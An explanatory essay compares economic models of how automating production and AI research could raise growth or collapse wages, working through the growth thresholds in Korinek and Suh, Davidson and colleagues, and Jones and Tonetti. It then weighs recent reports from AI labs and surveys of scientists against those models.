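Korinek and Suh split work into very small tasks and order them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet takes far less than walking over rough ground. Machines can do every task below a threshold, and only people can do the rest. The threshold rises exponentially over time, much as computing power has. The tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 in the simulations.

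If Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, output with that σ is

$$Y = \frac{A}{\Phi^2/K + (1-\Phi)^2/L}$$

as long as labour is scarce relative to capital. Labour stops being scarce when Φ reaches K/(K + L). Suppose an economy has four units of capital for each unit of labour, and a unit of either can do the same amount of work. When machines can do 80% of tasks, each task gets the same input whether machines or people do it. Beyond 80%, people would crowd into too few tasks, so some of them take work that machines can also do. They then earn only what a machine earns. Output becomes A(K + L), and the wage and the return on capital both equal A.

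Wages can therefore collapse before machines can do everything. Automation first raises wages, because abundant capital takes over more tasks and makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later it lowers them, because workers compete for fewer tasks. Given the simulations' initial capital stock, labour stops being scarce once machines can do 82% of tasks. The wage starts at about 1.4 in the model's units and ends at 0.5, a fall of almost two thirds.

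### The four scenarios

The scenarios differ mainly in how task complexity is distributed, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) explains. Automation never finishes if some human tasks are always too complex for machines, but it finishes on a definite date if human abilities have an upper limit. Korinek and Suh took the dates for the two AGI scenarios from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in 2023 that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

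| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | grows by about 2% a year | rise roughly with output |
| Baseline AGI | all tasks within 20 years | eventually grows by 18% a year | rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | all tasks within 5 years | reaches 18% growth sooner | collapse after about 3 years |
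| Burst of automation | many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | grows more slowly after the burst | collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

In the business-as-usual scenario, long-run growth equals the rate of automation divided by 1 − σ, or 1%/0.5 = 2%. Wages recover after the burst of automation because people keep building capital while some tasks still need workers, so labour becomes scarce again. Wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With these parameters, they grow fastest in the long run when machines take on 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse if the rate stays above 18%. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation to protect wages eventually sacrifices almost all the output that full automation would have made possible.

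The 18% comes from the saving decisions of households. After full automation, the return on capital stays at A however many machines people build, because the machines no longer need workers. Households then choose a growth rate of

$$g = \frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta} = \frac{0.5-0.04-0.1}{2} = 18\%$$

Here ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, δ is the share of capital that wears out each year, and η is how much households dislike uneven consumption over time. TFP stays at 0.5, so all the growth comes from capital accumulation.

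The 18% growth rate depends on households more than doubling their savings rate, as well as on machines doing all the work. In the model, households save about a quarter of output at the start of the simulations, when growth is 2%, and 56% in the long run. If they still saved a quarter after full automation, output would grow by 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 2.5% a year.

This growth also falls short of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. To reach that threshold of 30%, A would have to be 0.74 instead of 0.5. If A is constant, a resource in fixed supply eventually stops growth. When Korinek and Suh give such a resource 10% of income in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity after 25.

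### Adding automated research

In an extension, Korinek and Suh let A depend on research, which also consists of tasks that machines gradually take over. If Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do, the idea production function is

$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta}K_A^{\Gamma}L_A^{1-\Gamma}$$

where $K_A$ and $L_A$ are the capital and labour in research. Output becomes infinite at a finite date if

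$$\frac{\Gamma}{1-\Phi} > \beta$$

This is the condition from Trammell and Korinek's literature review, with Γ in place of λ and Φ in place of α. If β is 3, machines would have to do more than 75% of the tasks in both research and production. Davidson gives the same condition in an appendix and also gets 75%. He puts capital's current share at 40% in both activities, which makes the left side 0.67, far below 3.

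The proof assumes that people save a constant share of income, that the split of capital between research and production never changes and that capital doesn't wear out. The number of researchers is fixed, and workers can't move between research and production. The most important change from the main model is setting σ to one instead of 0.5, which removes the weak links, the tasks that hold back total output however productive the others become. For this reason, Davidson gives limited weight to thresholds like 75%. If σ between capital and labour is below one in both research and production, his models produce no hyperbolic growth at realistic values of β. Korinek and Suh do run one simulation with a more general production function and households that choose how much to save, and output still becomes infinite shortly after year 10.

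Workers always earn at least A. In the main model A is constant, so wages stay low after they collapse. If research is automated and machines improve A without limit, wages also rise without limit, although labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to slow this growth eventually, but they don't model fixed resources and automated research together.

### What each work takes as given

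Davidson uses other forecasts for the probability that AI will be able to replace workers, while Korinek and Suh assume a date. Neither work explains the timing, so their results are conditional on these inputs. Much of the gap between Davidson's 30% chance of explosive growth and Korinek and Suh's scenario with 18% growth comes from this difference in approach.

Davidson's argument from history depends on automated research, since past growth accelerated because more people had more ideas. Another of his arguments requires only automated production, which makes growth accelerate as long as technology keeps improving for reasons outside the model. If technology stops improving, growth settles at the savings rate times A, minus depreciation. Korinek and Suh's numbers give 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 18%, so the two works agree exactly on this point, and the 18% doesn't depend on machines doing research.

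If machines do all the research but production still needs people, the argument for explosive growth is weaker, because the economy-wide β is too high for growth to keep accelerating. Davidson still expects explosive growth, mainly because automated researchers could work out how to automate production. He also cites lower estimates of β for computer hardware (about 0.2) and machine-learning software (about 0.15), where better technology would directly increase the number of AI researchers.

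## How much automation would it take, and how far do bottlenecks slow it?

Returns to research across the whole economy are too low for automated research alone to cause explosive growth, but they are much higher in software and computer hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these sectors in one model, in which growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13% of the work in production and in every kind of research. In the main simulation, output becomes infinite within six years. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) includes bottlenecks in a model fitted to about 70 years of American data. If past patterns continue, growth in that model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

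### Adding up the feedback

How much work AI can do depends on how efficient its software is, how good chips are for their price, and how much the economy spends on them. The product of the three is effective computing power. In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth is explosive if

$$f_Y + f_S\, r_S + f_H\, r_H + \frac{f_A\, r_A}{1-\alpha} > 1$$

Each $f$ is the share of tasks that AI does in one sector, which can be the production of goods and services ($Y$), software research ($S$), hardware research ($H$) or the research that raises TFP generally ($A$). Each $r$ is the return to research, λ/β, in that sector. Davidson and colleagues put $r$ at about 1 for software, 5 for hardware and 0.32 for the economy as a whole.

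Suppose effective computing power rises by 1%. If AI does a fifth of hardware research, the input to that research rises by 0.2%, and chips eventually become 5 × 0.2 = 1% better. Software improves by $f_S r_S$ percent in the same way. General research raises TFP by $f_A r_A$ percent, and output rises by more than that because a richer economy accumulates capital, hence the division by 1 − α. AI's work in production raises output by another $f_Y$ percent, and the extra output pays for more chips. The four terms add up to the further rise in effective computing power from the first 1%. If that rise is above 1%, each round of feedback is larger than the one before.

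The thresholds are easy to check by hand. With a capital share of one third, $r_A/(1-\alpha)$ is 0.48. If AI does the same share $f$ of the work everywhere, the sum is $f$ × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.48) = 7.48$f$, which passes one when $f$ is a little over 13%. If AI works only on hardware research, the sum passes one when AI's share of that work exceeds 20%. Automating all general research and nothing else gives only 0.48, in line with Trammell and Korinek's result that the economy is about halfway to the threshold.

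Hardware supplies two thirds of the total in the 13% case. If its returns were 1 instead of 5, AI would have to do 29% of the work everywhere. A figure of 5 fits the history of Moore's law. In Bloom and colleagues' data, transistor density on chips grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7%. But chips are an unusually successful technology, and the estimate is little guide to how long the trend can last.

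### The six-year simulation

In the simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. The sum is then 1 + 0.05 × (1 + 5 + 0.48) = 1.32. Software contributes exactly one, so the 5% elsewhere pushes the sum above the threshold of one.

This makes the result sensitive to the estimate for software. If returns in software were 0.6, the sum would be 0.92 and growth would not explode. Estimates of software returns have also changed a lot. The β that Davidson cited for machine-learning software in 2021 implies returns of nearly 7 if λ is one.

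The condition determines whether growth explodes, but the date depends on further assumptions. Davidson and colleagues assume that automation jumps to its new level at once and that the economy invests a very large share of its output. They also set σ to one, which removes weak links. Growth takes off more slowly in a variant in their appendix. The six-year figure is therefore better read as an indication of how fast the feedback could be if little slowed it than as a forecast.

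### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti first examine past automation. In their model, output depends on many tasks that are gross complements, and either people or machines can do each task. A firm automates a task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine keeps improving, while a worker would have improved little.

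They estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Capital's share of costs averaged 35%, so this lead added about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. Everything else contributed about −0.1 points, which brings the total close to the measured 1.2%.

Jones and Tonetti then calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the tasks they already did. As those tasks became cheap, their share of costs would have shrunk to almost nothing (capital's actual share in 2023 was 42%), so further improvements would hardly have mattered. The calculation assumes machines would have improved just as fast without new uses, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge may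 not be true.

The 87% depends on σ, set to 0.3, and the speed of automation, both of which are uncertain. The speed comes from OpenAI's Deep Research, a language model tool that listed the essential tasks in each sector and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over an average of 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

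| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | at least 2.2 | at least 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | at least 3.6 | at least 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | at least 6.2 | at least 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | at least 0.1 | no figure |

A loss of more than 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The conclusion holds for every value of σ in the table, but not if the automation rate is halved. In that case, people's own improvement and other sources could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth. Automation's true contribution might still be large, because these figures are lower bounds, but the method could no longer show that. Jones and Tonetti describe the numbers in the March 2026 version as preliminary and plan to repeat the measurement many times to see how much it varies.

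### What weak links do to the gains

The same model gives a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share $s$ of GDP, while the inputs to all other tasks stay the same. Output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

This is the formula behind Benjamin Jones's exchange with Davidson, with the share of tasks replaced by a share of GDP, which is easier to measure. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 1% when σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider half of all paid work, or a third of GDP, as a stand-in for cognitive work. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by 18% in their rounding (the formula gives 19%). With σ at 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and with σ at 0.75 output would more than triple.

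These figures apply if displaced workers stay idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and be as productive as the people already doing them, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) and the gain would be about 78%. Retrained accountants probably won't be as productive as experienced electricians, so the actual gain should be somewhere in between.

The evidence that σ is well below one is fairly good. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates should be upper limits for σ, because they include the extra flexibility that firms gain by automating more tasks. The share of income going to owners of information technology is further evidence. It rose to about 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though the quantity of computing has grown enormously. If tasks were easy to substitute for one another, cheaper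 computing should have attracted a growing share of spending.

### From static gains to growth

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3. In the model, research uses the same mix of human and machine work as the rest of the economy, so automation speeds up research. New ideas then improve machines and allow more automation.

The model has two calibrations. In the first, machines improve as they have in private business generally. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Part of even this acceleration comes from a separate assumption that an unexplained drag on productivity, initially 0.6 percentage points a year, slowly fades to zero.

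In the second calibration, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. Such a break with the past has not yet appeared and may never do so, so the roughly forty years it takes for income to become infinite are more informative than the date when it does.

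Whether growth explodes again depends on a feedback sum that has to exceed one. Jones and Tonetti show that it is approximately

$$\frac{g_\ell + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

Here $g_\ell$ is how fast people get better at their tasks (0.5% a year), $x$ is the share of the remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and $g_Y$ is initial output growth of 3%. With $x$ at 1.7%, the sum is just under one, and growth approaches a steady long-run rate of 19% a year over centuries. With $x$ at 4%, as in computers, the sum is about 2.

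The first calibration is so close to the threshold that its long-run forecast is very uncertain. Raising σ to 0.5 brings the sum to 1.3, while halving the automation rate lowers it to 0.6. Neither change would necessarily make much difference to the forecast for the next few decades.

### Six years or forty?

Davidson and colleagues' simulation, with a feedback sum of 1.32, explodes within six years, while Jones and Tonetti's computer calibration, with a sum of about 2, takes forty years to explode. The sums aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the papers differ more about how quickly feedback works than about whether it can be strong enough to cause an explosion.

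They don't differ much on returns to research either. In Jones and Tonetti's model, 1% more research eventually makes machines 1.4% more productive, or 3.3% in the computer calibration. Both figures are well above the economy-wide return and fall between Davidson and colleagues' values for software and hardware.

The value of σ explains much of the gap. When σ is one, AI's share of costs doesn't shrink as AI gets cheaper. AI can therefore cause an explosion with 13% of the work, even though machines of all kinds already do 81% of tasks in Jones and Tonetti's data and growth is still about 2%. Suppose instead that σ is 0.3 and AI does 20% of hardware research by cost, just enough for an explosion. If AI's work then becomes ten times cheaper relative to human work, its share of costs falls to about 5%, and the hardware term falls from 1 to 0.24. AI has to keep taking over new tasks to keep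 the feedback going.

This makes the speed of automation decisive. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's historical calibration, machines start by taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, a pace that would halve the number left to people in about 41 years. At the computer industry's pace, it would halve in about 17 years. In the six-year simulation, AI takes over all of software research at once.

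If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth can't explode when σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks might include comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. With σ at 0.3, if machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but never managed the last 5%, output would be 3.6 times as high. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. But this limit matters only in the long run. In the historical calibration, paths with and without such tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

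Jones and Tonetti have the better evidence on σ. But their automation rates come from machines that each did a narrow range of things, and a general-purpose AI could take over tasks much faster. The historical record can't show whether it will, so evidence of how AI is affecting research now is more useful.

### Evidence from AI laboratories and scientists

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company also says that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

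Days of work are a poor measure of the share of research that AI has taken over. An agent that runs ten times as many experiments does more work, even if progress still depends on a person deciding which results to pursue, and people at OpenAI still make those decisions and set the priorities. So three days out of four doesn't mean that AI does 75% of software research. If it did, 5% automation elsewhere would already bring Davidson and colleagues' sum to 1.07. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as code written and experiments run, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

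Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, the subject of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Weak links could explain the lack of a significant speed-up. If writing code accounted for a third of the cost of AI research and became free, research would speed up by only about 19%, assuming σ is 0.3 and all other work is unchanged.

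The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic in an interview on 29 November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so the two statements are compatible. AI can contribute a great deal to each new model while the overall pace stays the same, if each improvement is also harder to find. The October figures are firmer evidence about speed, but they are slightly older, and the situation is changing quickly.

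Scientists in other fields describe similar bottlenecks. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a need to check what AI produces. These are self-reports, and many of the researchers behind the survey work for Google, but a growing backlog is what one would expect if σ is below one within research and AI has made ideas easier to produce, leaving tests as the scarce input.

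### What to look for in economic data

American productivity statistics adjusted for utilisation don't yet show an acceleration. This is evidence against large gains from AI in production so far, but much weaker evidence against gains in research. Trammell and Korinek point out that an acceleration led by research would give little warning in such data. Research is a small part of GDP, so it could speed up a great deal before new ideas were used widely enough to affect the total. On Jones and Tonetti's faster path, growth stays above its historical rate for decades before the explosion, leaving plenty of time to notice. On a six-year path, statisticians might still be revising the first unusual figures when the fastest growth began.

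The share of income that goes to computing should be a better early sign than growth. If it rose for several years while computing kept getting cheaper, AI would probably be taking over tasks faster than bottlenecks were reducing the value of those tasks. Capital's overall share is harder to interpret. It rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023 in Jones and Tonetti's data, but they assume perfect competition, so higher monopoly profits would also show up as a higher capital share.

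Within the laboratories, the most useful measure would be progress after adjusting for added computing power and staff. Reports so far are mostly about software. Davidson and colleagues' condition requires software research to be almost completely automated, unless AI also does some of the work in other areas. It requires only a fifth of hardware research to be automated, so the share of chip research that AI does would be more informative than the share of code it writes.
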